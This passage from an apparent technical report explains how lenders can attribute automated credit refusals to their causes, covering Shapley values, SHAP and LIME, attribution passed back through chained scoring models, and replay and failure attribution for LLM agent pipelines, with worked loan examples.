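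For a plain scorecard, Shapley values give the same answer as subtraction, because each factor's share is the difference in points. A lender that averages these shares over people who narrowly passed is using exactly the CFPB's first example method. Shapley values therefore naturally extend what the commentary describes, which helps a lender argue that they comply. But the commentary has no example of a joint effect, so it offers little guidance on how to divide one among the factors, which is the step that distinguishes the newer method.

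### Which approved applicant to compare with

In the Wells Fargo example, the refused applicant missed approval by 0.22 in log-odds. The method divided a gap more than 14 times as large, because it compared the applicant with a reference case that was much safer than approval required. It therefore mostly explained the difference between a borderline applicant and an excellent one.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference case open. They mention the median of each input, the nearest point the model would approve, and the nearest approved point the applicant could reach by changing only some inputs. They see two drawbacks in using the nearest point. The lender estimates the approval boundary from data, so its position is uncertain, and a comparison that differs from one customer to the next may be harder to explain.

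Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference case close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and the pass mark separates those two outcomes. One of the CFPB's example methods uses people near the pass mark. A notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the pass mark does this poorly.

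This argument is persuasive, but it only narrows the choice. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and trained a model that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They first picked those people at random, then picked the ones whose records the model treated most like the applicant's. This switch changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Keeping the comparison group the same but replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

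The table shows one of those applicants, who was using 53% of a credit limit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. The figures are shares of the gap in log-odds, and rounding causes small differences.

| Factor | Compared with random people who just passed | Compared with similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit, such as cards | −0.07 | 1.14 |
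| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other factors | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so the applicant's borrowing did not stand out, but only 54% of them had ever missed a payment. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, and they used only 27% of their limits on average. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, and they regard the choice between the groups as a matter of policy. The random group is closer to the CFPB's example, which averages over everyone near the pass mark, so a US lender could defend it more easily. A comparison with similar people may be more useful to an applicant who can pay down a card but can't undo a missed payment. A lender should settle the rule for choosing a group before it sees any applications.

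### LIME, and one lender's account of its practice

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates altered copies of an application, runs the model on them, gives the closest copies the most weight and fits a simple linear formula to the results (Patel, 2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*). The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the score responds to changes near the applicant, whereas Shapley values divide up the difference between the applicant's score and somebody else's. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit refusals because an approved case can be so far from the applicant that a formula fitted around the applicant no longer describes the model.

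SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, usually replaces the single reference case with a background sample of people. Common versions estimate the shares by random sampling, as LIME does, so two runs on the same application can give different numbers. Patel measured this on 120 people, using a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP. Patel also replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, in six versions. In all six, SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its random variation, and for 45% to 94% of people the change was large even though the predicted category stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were typically identical. This is fairly reassuring for notices that list reasons without figures, because they depend only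 on the ranking, although Patel altered only one input in one dataset.

In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the US lending company Upstart says it computes SHAP values for every input, adds them up within predefined groups of similar inputs and ranks the groups by how much they hurt the application. It then checks the direction of the effect. High balances usually count against people, but a complex model may give someone a worse score for low balances, and "balances too high" would then be false. Upstart scores how well each phrase fits the applicant's data and picks another if the fit is poor. If missing data lowered the applicant's chances, the notice refers to a lack of information. When the account was written, before the end of 2024, Upstart was preparing to have a language model draft the wording for each group and a person review it.

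The table above shows why the direction check is needed. The age of the credit file counts against the applicant in the random comparison, even though that applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a young file lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit. A lender could truthfully give "age of credit file" as a reason, but not "credit history too short". Nair and colleagues would prevent such cases by constraining the model so that, for example, a longer credit history can never increase the predicted risk. In their simulation, the constraint did not reduce accuracy. The constrained model scored 0.797 on new data for ranking defaulters above other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the unconstrained model scored 0.787.

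Adding up SHAP values within a group is more questionable. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value is not always the sum of its members' values. In the Wells Fargo example, the two measures of debt balances for the applicant with overdue accounts have separate values that add up to −0.17, but their value as a group is −0.33. That difference would not have changed the notice, but a similar one could when two groups have close values. Upstart gives no figures on how often the two calculations lead to different reasons.

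### Joint effects and single corrections

Shanklin and colleagues test the Wells Fargo procedure with a small example. A short credit history and high use of credit limits together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

If credit history switches to the applicant's value first, it adds nothing, and high use of credit then adds the full 4. Reversing the order swaps these contributions, so each factor adds 2 on average.

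| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, and leave out the two factors that would each help most if corrected. Correcting the two named factors would lower the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting missed payments and the use of credit limits would lower them by 7. If the file overstated how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would give them no reason to check that entry. Listing four reasons would avoid the problem here, but it could recur in a model with more factors.

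Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always give the lender the right reasons, as Shanklin and colleagues show with another case. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any credit for the penalty, even though the two of them caused it.

This is overdetermination, where two or more factors would each have produced the decision alone. The invented loan case is also overdetermined. The recorded data fail both tests in the final rule, so correcting only the ratio or only the income check would not change the decision.

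If the either/or penalty is also 4, the Shapley values of its two factors are again 2 and 2, because whichever factor switches first adds the full 4. An applicant could remove the joint effect by correcting either factor, but would have to correct both to remove the either/or penalty. Because the Shapley values are the same in both cases, the applicant can't tell from them which case applies. Sudjianto and Burakov make a related point about evidence. If a file contains two copies of the same missed payment, neither copy adds information once the other is known, although the missed payment predicts default. A lender can distinguish these situations by running the model with each factor corrected alone and then with each pair corrected together.

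### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have tried to settle such choices by measuring faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests:

- Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and sets the rest to a baseline. The less the score falls, the better the explanation.
- Comprehensiveness does the reverse. It sets the named inputs to the baseline and keeps the rest, and a larger fall is better.
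- Infidelity uses the explanation's numbers to predict how the score will change when the inputs change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.

They then construct a model with four inputs for which a different explanation does best on each of the three tests. The score for the case is 20, and a higher score means stronger support for the decision. Setting the inputs to the baseline one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation names two inputs.

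| Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The tests conflict because some inputs affect the score jointly. Inputs 1 and 2 matter most when changed one at a time, as the infidelity test does in this example. But they can't support the decision by themselves, since the score falls from 20 to 1 when only those two remain. Inputs 3 and 4 look unimportant because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. Removing only input 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing only input 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. In a scorecard whose points simply add, all three tests would rank the same explanation first, because the inputs with the largest single effects would also preserve the most points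 when kept and lose the most when removed.

Shanklin and colleagues don't take the disagreement to mean that some of the tests are faulty. A bare list of reasons could mean that these factors were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them, and for a given model one of these claims can be true and the other false. Whoever evaluates the list has to decide which claim it makes before testing whether that claim is accurate. They can justify that decision by appealing to the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules on what an organisation must disclose, and the purposes of disclosure.

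For US credit notices, all three support a reference case near the pass mark, but they don't settle how to treat joint effects. One advantage of Shapley values is that they divide a joint effect among factors instead of counting it in full for each. But the law requires principal reasons and doesn't define them as the largest shares of a gap, and a notice is also supposed to help people find errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave this conflict open. They also show that picking the factors with the largest Shapley values amounts to picking the notice that does best on one test of faithfulness. A lender that reported a good result on that test would only confirm that it had followed its own procedure.

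Until a regulator or court decides the matter, a lender could reasonably use Shapley values to rank the factors, then add any factor whose correction alone would have reversed the refusal. Adding these factors would help catch errors, and the notice would still name only factors that the model scored. The lender would also need to check pairs of factors, because when either of two factors is enough for a refusal, correcting only one would not reverse it.

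### Known faults, and what followed

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that LIME, SHAP and other methods often gave substantially different attributions for the same model, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences. Some disagreement was to be expected, because some methods measure the slope of the score near the applicant while others measure each input's share of a gap between scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead applied SHAP to different types of model. It found that models that made the same predictions could still have different attributions, so an applicant could get different advice depending on which model the lender used. A lender therefore can't explain a complex model's score by using attributions from a simpler model, even if their predictions match.

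More recent tests suggest that the methods are better at identifying important inputs than at showing how those inputs affect the output. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined groups of models that were about equally accurate. LIME and SHAP found the top inputs in most cases, but neither fully captured which way the output moved when an input changed. This is another reason for a direction check like Upstart's.

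Manipulation is a more serious concern when the lender produces the explanation. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone could hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which look like no real applicant, so a developer can build a model that discriminates on real records but not on those. Patel cites later work by Hwang and colleagues showing that ordinary data preparation, such as putting ages into bands, can also make a discriminatory model appear neutral. The Wells Fargo procedure has some of the same weakness as LIME and SHAP because it runs the model on mixtures of two people's records. Grouping related inputs helps by keeping one person's balance from being combined with another's credit limit, but unrealistic combinations can still occur across groups.

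In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also prove limits on what attribution can show. They consider methods like SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap and which treat an input separately when its effect is separate. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only the shares may do no better than guessing at whether a higher value of an input would raise or lower the score. Two models can produce the same shares and respond in opposite ways to a change in the applicant's income, because the shares also depend on how each model treats reference cases far from the applicant. Even a share of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs.

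*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) has since shown when an attribution for one case tells its reader something about how the model treats other cases. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values tell the reader nothing about other cases, because a deep enough tree can match any finite set of other predictions without changing the SHAP values for this case. If the depth has a known limit, the number of branches is limited too, and the SHAP values rule out some behaviour. The theorem doesn't measure how much they rule out, and an explanation can be informative in this sense while revealing very little. The result still suggests that an auditor can learn more from an attribution if they also know how complex the model can be or how stable its outputs are.

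### What holds for one fixed model

These theorems limit what someone can infer about a model from its attributions, but they don't make the attributions false. They matter less to a lender that can run the model itself. Once the lender has fixed the model, the factors and the reference case, it can calculate the Shapley values by arithmetic, and anyone with the same materials can check them. With six factors, 64 runs cover every combination of the applicant's values and those of one reference case. Nair and colleagues consider exact calculation practical for up to about 20 inputs, which takes roughly a million runs.

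The same runs show which corrections, alone or together, would have changed the decision. The lender can then report a result it has observed, such as "the model would have approved this application if card use had been 27% and nothing else had changed." This is true only of that model, file and replacement value, but a court or an applicant can test it. If the lender also records its reference rule, groupings and direction checks, an outsider can see why it named those factors and not others.

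The calculation can't show whether an input is true or whether a factor is a proper ground for refusal, which depends on the lender's policy and the law. In the invented loan case, running the final rule with different values correctly shows that the refusal depended on a debt ratio of 50% and an unverified income. But both are inputs to that rule, so attribution within it couldn't reveal that the document agent had missed a pay slip.

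## Trace the score back through the models that fed it

Attribution may show that a lender refused someone mainly because of a low fraud score. That explanation can be accurate for the lender's model, but the score is another model's output, not a fact about the applicant. The applicant can't check it against a bank statement and doesn't know what would raise it. Before writing a notice, the lender needs to know which details about the applicant lowered the score and how much each contributed to the refusal.

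The lender needs to measure every factor's contribution on the same scale, so asking the fraud firm to explain its score isn't enough. The firm might reply that a short credit history worsened the applicant's fraud score by 15 points, but the lender can't compare 15 fraud points with the effect of a high card balance on its own model.

### Passing shares back from model to model

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proposed a method for this. The bank compares the applicant with a reference case and divides the gap between their results among the inputs to its own model, one of which is the fraud score. The fraud firm does the same for its model, dividing the gap between the two fraud scores among the details it used. It then rescales those shares so that they add up to the share that the bank gave the fraud score. In symbols, the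 share of detail j in the bank's result is

ψⱼ = φⱼ × ψₛ / (s − s′)

Here φⱼ is the detail's share of the gap in the fraud score, ψₛ is the fraud score's share of the gap in the bank's result, and s and s′ are the fraud scores of the applicant and the reference case. If the two scores are equal, the method sets the fraction to 0. For a longer series of models, the method repeats the step for each link.

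In an invented example, the applicant's result from the bank's model is 1.2 lower than the reference case's. The bank attributes a drop of 0.4 to heavy use of credit limits and a drop of 0.8 to the fraud score. The applicant's fraud score is 55 and the reference case's is 75, so each of the 20 points between them lowers the bank's result by 0.8 ÷ 20 = 0.04.

| Detail used by the fraud firm | Share of the gap in the fraud score | Share of the gap in the bank's result |
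|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest account | −15 | −0.6 |
| Accounts opened recently | −5 | −0.2 |
| Total | −20 | −0.8 |

The bank can now rank details from both firms. The age of the oldest account comes first with −0.6, followed by the use of credit limits with −0.4 and recently opened accounts with −0.2.

Chen and colleagues prove that the shares always add up to the full gap in the bank's result. They repeat the calculation for many reference applicants and average the results. Using a single average applicant is quicker, but gives different answers if the models aren't linear.

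### What the firms have to exchange

Neither firm needs to see the other's model. The bank explains its own model, then sends the fraud score's share to the fraud firm and the credit score's share to the credit firm. Each firm divides its share among the details it used and returns the results. The bank combines them into one explanation for the applicant. All the firms must agree to take part and use the same reference applicants.

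An exchange like this would let a credit agency and a lender explain a decision together. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice feared that nobody would give that explanation. However, the exchange requires every firm to have records on the same reference applicants, and it shows the bank which details the other firms use and roughly how much they count. If the fraud model is a simple weighted sum, a bank that knows the details of the applicant and the reference case can work out the weights.

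### The home-equity experiment

Chen and colleagues tried the method on anonymised applications from real homeowners for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their home. The task was to predict who would repay within two years. They removed an existing risk estimate from the data because it was opaque, which left 22 features. Three of these, all about when applicants had opened accounts, went into a simulated fraud model. Nine more, mostly about past payments, went into a simulated credit model. The bank's model combined the two scores with the remaining ten features.

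The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681 on new applications, which is modest for ranking good borrowers above bad ones, since chance is 0.5. The researchers trained the so-called fraud model to predict repayment, like the other two models. A real fraud score measures something else and might interact with credit risk in ways the experiment couldn't show.

The researchers explained 1,000 applications, comparing each with 100 others. The fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs to the bank's model. When the researchers passed each score's share back to that score's own inputs, they found that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last missed payment.

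The direction of that last effect is odd. Chen and colleagues report that fewer months since the last missed payment pointed to a better borrower. This is probably because the dataset uses a negative code for people with no missed payments, and the model treats that code as a very low number of months. A lender that skipped the direction check could tell an applicant that their last missed payment was too long ago.

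To test the attributions, the researchers replaced the five features with the largest shares and measured how much the bank's output changed. Their method did about as well as the best methods that need access to all three models, and ran several orders of magnitude faster. Their test was a form of the comprehensiveness test, which other tests of faithfulness can contradict. The results are also averages over many applicants, so a method could do well and still give some people the wrong reasons.

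For high-stakes decisions, Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to calculate exact attributions or to use models that people can understand directly. They consider their method better suited to finding faults in models. But they see promise in it where firms keep their models secret, as with credit scores, because they think the alternatives aren't feasible there. The journal version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), adds that the method is biased relative to true Shapley values and accepts this in return for speed.

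Both versions warn that two systems that always produce the same outputs can receive different attributions. The reasons given to an applicant can therefore depend on where one firm's model ends and the next begins, even if moving that boundary would never change a decision.

### When two changes cancel out

Suppose a score is an applicant's monthly income minus their monthly spending, in thousands of dollars. The reference applicant earns 5 and spends 3. The refused applicant earns 7 and spends 5. The refused applicant's income and spending are each higher by 2, so the two applicants have the same score of 2.

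The score is the same in both cases, so its share in the bank's model is 0, and rescaling gives income and spending 0 each. If the bank's model adds the score to its total, attribution through both models at once gives income +2 and spending −2. If the spending figure is wrong and should be 3 instead of 5, correcting it would raise the applicant's total by 2, which might be enough for approval. But an applicant told that spending contributed 0 would have no reason to check it.

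Both models in this example are linear, meaning they only add up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. Chen and colleagues state that their method gives exact Shapley values when every model is linear. But their derivation divides by the gap between the refused applicant's score and a reference applicant's score, so it doesn't hold when that gap is zero. Zero gaps will be rare when scores are finely graded, and averaging over many reference applicants reduces their effect. But they will be common if the upstream model passes on a risk band or a yes/no flag, because many reference applicants will have the same value as the refused one.

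A gap close to zero can cause worse errors if the next model has a cut-off. Suppose the applicant spends 4.9 instead of 5, so their score is 2.1, and the bank's model adds one point for any score above 2.05. Rescaling multiplies the upstream shares by 1 ÷ 0.1, which gives 20 for income and −19 for spending. These add up to 1, as they should, but the true Shapley values are 1 for income and 0 for spending.

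### When one factor is enough

With a cut-off, a factor that made no difference can also get some of the blame. Suppose a credit firm adds 1 penalty point for a recent credit inquiry and 3 for a missed payment, and the bank refuses anyone with 3 points or more. The refused applicant has both, and the reference applicant has neither.

| Penalties that apply | Total | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|
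| Neither | 0 | Approve |
| Inquiry only | 1 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 3 | Refuse |
| Both | 4 | Refuse |

The bank attributes the whole refusal to the total of 4. Rescaling divides the refusal in proportion to the points, with a quarter attributed to the inquiry and three quarters to the missed payment. The inquiry's Shapley value is 0 because adding it never changes the decision, and the missed payment's is 1. The inquiry would still appear in a notice with two reasons.

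The error arises because rescaling treats all the upstream model's inputs as a single group. It finds the group's share exactly, then divides it according to each input's effect on the score, without checking what the bank's model would output for a total of 1 or 3. Chen and colleagues discuss a variant that separates inputs that raise the score from inputs that lower it. This would correct the income and spending example, but here both penalties push the total in the same direction, so their shares would stay the same. Using more groups can improve the approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

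Lenders use cut-offs constantly, so this is the more worrying of the two failures. Firms could avoid both without handing over their models. The credit firm would calculate a score for each combination of the applicant's and the reference case's details, and the bank would run its own model on each of those scores. The penalty example needs only the four totals in the table. With 22 features there are about 4.2 million combinations for each reference case, so the firms would first have to group the features into a few factors. The credit firm might object because the bank would learn more about its model, but exact shares for a few factors are easier to defend in court than approximate shares for many.

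### Where the numbers stop

In the invented loan case, the lender can trace shares of the refusal back from the final rule to the recorded income. The reference case is the same application with the pay slips read correctly. Because either of the two failed tests is enough for a refusal, the debt ratio and the unverified income each have a Shapley value of ½. The debts are the same in both cases, so the ratio's ½ passes back entirely to the recorded income. The verification result came from comparing the recorded income with the stated income, which is also the same in both cases, so its ½ goes to the recorded income too, giving it the whole share. A lender that explained only the final rule would report two problems, although both came from the same error in the recorded income.

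This calculation treats the verification agent as a fixed formula, which is a generous assumption for a component built on a language model. The method can't be applied one step further back, at the document agent, because that agent produced its figure from images of pay slips, with no list of numbered inputs to trace it back to.

Feature attribution needs the same list of inputs for the applicant and the reference case. But one applicant might send two pay slips and another a tax return and a letter from an employer, and an agent's message can mention anything it found in them. There is also no obvious way to simulate a missing message. If an investigator deletes the sentence "income could not be verified", the next agent may treat the omission as a pass, or stop and ask for the missing check. If the investigator instead substitutes a sentence from another person's file, it may contradict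 the rest of the application. In each case, the result depends partly on how the next agent handles an incomplete or inconsistent file.

The route through the pipeline can also change. In the loan case, a different recorded income can change whether the verification agent should order a second reading. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the same agents can produce different effects when they act in a different order, and that each rerun can rewrite the text that later agents read. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so a different outcome may be unrelated to the investigator's change.

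Jiang and colleagues set out conditions under which ordinary Shapley values still make sense for agents. The result must depend only on which agents take part, not on their order, the record must show everything relevant, and no agent's contribution may mask another's. A drafting agent and a reviewer that pass a draft back and forth would usually fail the condition on order.

They also propose a method that needs no reruns. A language model reads the trace of one run and links each part of the final answer that earns or loses marks to the earlier statements it came from. A program then finds the smallest sets of agents that could have supported each part and divides the credit among them. This is the nearest equivalent of rescaling for text, since it also works backwards from the result.

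On 50 medical questions, the method's ranking of three agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking by exact Shapley values (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.575 for removing one agent at a time. The test met the conditions by design because the agents worked on separate parts of each question, and real pipelines will often be harder. One recurring mistake was missing that either of two routes would have been enough for the result, as either failed test would have been in the loan case. The links are also one language model's reading of the trace, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that a single correct set of links exists.

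### Whether missing parts make Shapley values meaningless

Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that Shapley values can't meaningfully divide credit among the parts of an agentic system. The formula needs a result for every subset of the parts, but they say that in a pipeline whose parts depend on one another, most subsets produce nothing or are bound to fail. For example, a planning agent that needs a description of the documents can't run without the agent that reads them. They add that the parts multiply one another's effects, so the system's performance can't be divided into separate contributions.

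In at least one real design, most subsets of the agents cannot produce a decision. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HiveMind*, built a stock-trading system in which three analysts pass reports to three agents with different market outlooks, and a trader agent makes the decision. A subset can produce a trade only if it includes the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which is true of 49 of the 128 possible subsets. Xia and colleagues gave the other 79 a value of zero when calculating Shapley values. They also reused outputs that several subsets had in common, which cut the number of calls to language models from 448 to 73. Reusing outputs this way works only if the agents run in a fixed order without loops and always give the same output for the same input.

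Zero is a reasonable value for a trading system that makes no trades. It's harder to justify in lending, where a pipeline that produces no decision has neither approved nor refused anyone. Counting a missing decision as a refusal or as an approval would change the shares, and nothing about the application determines which is right.

Another solution is to replace the missing part. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran a module on a small default model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, instead of removing it, so the agent still worked in all 16 combinations. Each module's value measures how much better it does than this stand-in. The stand-in plays the same role as the reference case in a credit decision, and a stronger stand-in would generally leave less credit to divide among the modules.

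Some parts can be left out. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five agent components: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On questions that take several steps to answer, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 in accuracy, while planning had −0.029, so adding planning made the agent slightly worse on average. On school mathematics problems, an agent with three of the components got 43% right, while an agent with all five got 24%. These components are optional, so the results give little evidence about a chain in which each agent needs the previous agent's output.

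Shapley values also work when agents depend strongly on one another, because they were designed to divide joint effects. If a pipeline needs four agents and fails if any one is missing, each gets a quarter of the credit. But each would get a quarter for every application, whatever it did with the file, so an applicant would learn nothing from the split.

So Zhu and colleagues are largely right that removing agents is a poor way to explain a decision, although they are wrong that the values can't be calculated. The experiments with trading agents, modules and components all measure how much each part adds to performance over a period or a set of tasks, whereas a refused applicant is asking about one decision.

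For one decision, an investigator can leave every agent in place and change one agent's output. In the loan case, the investigator would replace the $2,800 that the document agent recorded with $4,000. The application then passes both tests, and the final rule approves the loan. The comparison makes sense because $4,000 is what the agent should have recorded. It's harder to replace an opinion, such as a fraud agent's remark that an application "looks inconsistent", because nobody knows what the correct remark would have been.

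### Attribution compared with reading the trace

Few studies have directly compared feature attribution with examining the trace. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, began with an ordinary prediction task, classifying job adverts as IT or non-IT. When they slightly altered the adverts, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable for a simple model (rank correlation 0.86) but less so for a neural network (0.61).

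They then examined agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025. Another model, GPT-5, read each trace without seeing the outcome and flagged breaches of six rules. For example, an agent breached the rule on state tracking if it lost track of facts such as which flight the customer had booked.

For the airline tasks, Chaduvula and colleagues also reduced each run to six yes/no flags, trained a simple model to predict success from the flags, and used SHAP to explain that model. The last column of the table gives the average size of each flag's SHAP value, ignoring its direction.

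| Rule | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions match the customer's request | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| State tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Correct use of tools | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Choice of tools | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Noticing and recovering from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Keeping to the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

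The state-tracking rule separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. Agents that broke it succeeded in 37.5% of runs, compared with 73.5% for the rest. SHAP ranked this rule second, which makes sense, but it ranked correct tool use almost as high, even though breaches of that rule were more common in successful runs. The researchers suggest that these breaches were minor errors that an agent could recover from.

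The paper's summary of the airline runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but the percentages in its table match 31 and 19. For instance, 52.6% is 10 out of 19, and no whole number out of 22 gives that figure. A difference of three runs matters because the main finding compares only 10 flagged failures with 6 flagged successes. The web tasks are even less informative because only two runs succeeded. The paper highlights that poor tool choice appeared only in failed web runs, but if successful and failed runs were both flagged at a rate of 48%, there would still be about a one in four chance that neither success was flagged.

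Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can show which kinds of error are associated with failure across many runs, but can't reliably locate what went wrong in a single run. Their experiment is a weak test of that claim because the six flags contain no information about individual steps, so no method given only the flags could have found the step that failed. The trace-based method also relied on GPT-5's judgement, and the researchers leave human checks to future work. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

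The conclusion is still plausible, because the trace records the order of events, which a list of features discards. However, each run in the study had a single agent, and the researchers caution that the results may not extend to several agents working together. A handover between agents adds places where a figure can go wrong, as when the document agent's $2,800 reached the verification agent.

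Finding failures is also a narrower task than giving reasons. An agent that fails a customer-service task has made an error, but a lender's pipeline can refuse a loan without making one. If the applicant's true debt ratio had been 50%, a search for errors in the trace would have found none, and the lender would still have owed the applicant its reasons.

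## Find out which agents changed the outcome

Two agents made mistakes in the invented loan case. The document agent missed a pay slip, and the verification agent recorded "income could not be verified" instead of ordering a second reading, as its instructions required. The lender's final rule then worked as written. To trace the refusal back to those mistakes, an investigator needs a record of what each agent received and did, and a way to test which actions changed the outcome.

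### What to record

Developers face a similar task when a group of agents gives a wrong answer. To study it, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assembled TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with unusually full records. Their software sat between the agents and the language models and copied every request and response, so the agents needed no changes. For each step, the record holds the agent's name, its complete input, its output and a log of any tool call, including what the agent sent and received. For each run, it also holds the task, every agent's instructions and tools, and the system's code.

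A lender could keep the same things, along with the version of each model.

| Record | What it would show in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Full input to the document agent | Whether both pay slips reached the agent |
| Each agent's output | The income of $2,800 and the note that income could not be verified |
| Tool calls | That no agent requested a second reading |
| Each agent's instructions | That a difference of more than 20% called for one |
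| Model versions and settings | Which system to run again |

The full input is easy to leave out because a log of the agents' messages already looks complete. In the loan case, such a log would contain the $2,800 but not the reason for it. The document agent may have overlooked the second pay slip, or a fault in the upload page may have kept the slip from reaching it, and the lender would need a different fix for each problem.

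Who&When, an earlier set of 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), stores the agents' outputs without their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its runs for this reason. They also removed parts of their own records to measure the effect. A language model found the step that caused the failure in about 30% of runs with the complete trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either the inputs or the information about the system.

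To replay a decision, the investigator needs more than a readable log, because the pipeline has to be restored to the exact state it was in before a given step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this by repeating every recorded action from the start, and it changes nothing until every response matches the original byte for byte. A lender should feed stored responses from credit agencies and other outside services into the replay, because a live request could return newer data. A live pipeline could also send the applicant a second refusal. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids both problems by using only simulated tools.

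The language models are the hardest part to reproduce. Shah notes that a model on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. The provider may also retire the model version that handled the application. A US lender can replay a decision throughout Regulation B's 25-month record-keeping period only if that version remains available.

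It is also harder to find out which agents changed the outcome when some come from outside suppliers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In the second kind, no organisation can reach the whole system on its own. A lender's contract with the supplier of its document agent should therefore cover the agent's inputs, instructions and version history.

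### How often reading the trace finds the right step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a wrong result. When Zhang and colleagues began work on Who&When, people did this by hand. Their three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 runs from 127 systems. The researchers then gave the logs to language models, which at best named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

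Accuracy was higher on TraceElephant than on Who&When. An agent that could search the full trace and had the correct answer to the original task identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen, Wang and colleagues also let it rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses, the figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3%. The gain for steps was six runs out of 220. The two datasets contain different failures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But when the researchers gave a model only the outputs from TraceElephant, accuracy fell to 51% for agents and 16% for steps, close to the Who&When results. This suggests that the fuller record accounts for much of the improvement.

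Two methods from autumn 2026 do much better on Who&When itself. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the step the experts had marked.

| Method | 126 short runs (8.7 messages on average) | 58 long runs (51.6 messages on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best original result (2025) | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| DCFA (September 2026) | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| BLADE (October 2026) | 54.0% | 31.0% |

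*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list suspicious steps, draw a graph of which steps depend on which, and propose a culprit. The method then moves along the graph in both directions to see whether correcting a neighbouring step would bring the final answer closer to the correct one. A language model predicts what the corrected run would have produced, without rerunning the agents, so the test is only as good as that prediction. The method also requires the correct answer. The figures in the table are the best from six models, and the averages were 44.8% for short runs and 20.7% for long ones.

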